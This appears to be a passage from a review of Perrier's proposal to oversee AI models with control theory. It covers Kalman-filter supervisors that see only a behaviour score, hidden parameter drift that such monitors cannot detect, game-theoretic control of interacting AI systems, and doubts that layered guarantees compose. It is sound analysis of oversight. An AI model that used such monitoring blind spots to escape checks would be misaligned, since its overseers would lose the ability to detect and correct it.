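yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

wₜ is the list of a model's internal parameters at step t, and uₜ is the change the training process makes to them. The score yₜ measures some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as how toxic its output is. The list c specifies how much each parameter affects the score, and ξₜ and vₜ are random noise. The supervisor sees only the score, so it estimates the parameters with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. It then chooses the change that keeps the expected penalty low.

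In control theory, if the equations are linear, the noise is normally distributed and the costs are quadratic, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller separately, and combining them gives the best overall design. The supervisor can therefore act well without observing the parameters directly.

Even in this simple model, the supervisor may miss large changes in the parameters. Suppose there are two parameters and the score is their sum plus noise. A score near 3 fits parameters of 1 and 2, but also −50 and 53. More readings help the supervisor estimate the sum but not the difference between the parameters, which random noise can make grow without limit. This is harmless if only the score matters, but if the difference affects some other behaviour, the supervisor has no warning of it.

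A real AI model has billions of parameters, and their effects on its behaviour are far from linear. Perrier argues that control theory has methods for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. This is true when engineers can bound the approximation's error, but he does not show how to do that for a large language model. He lists developing workable but faithful models as future research.

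Perrier proposes using game theory for several AI systems that affect one another. Each system has its own costs, and the designer works out which equilibrium their strategies would reach, then might change the costs, the communication or the permitted actions to reach a better one. He acknowledges that the equations may be too hard to solve. An equilibrium also does not necessarily serve the goal of the whole, as with the drivers in Braess's paradox.

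The stack is useful as a checklist of where controls could go and which layers they depend on. The claim that guarantees from separate layers will combine into a guarantee for the whole system is harder to establish. Perrier leaves the design and verification of controls that combine in this way to future research. Until someone proves the claim, a system could pass the checks at every layer and still fail because of how the layers interact.
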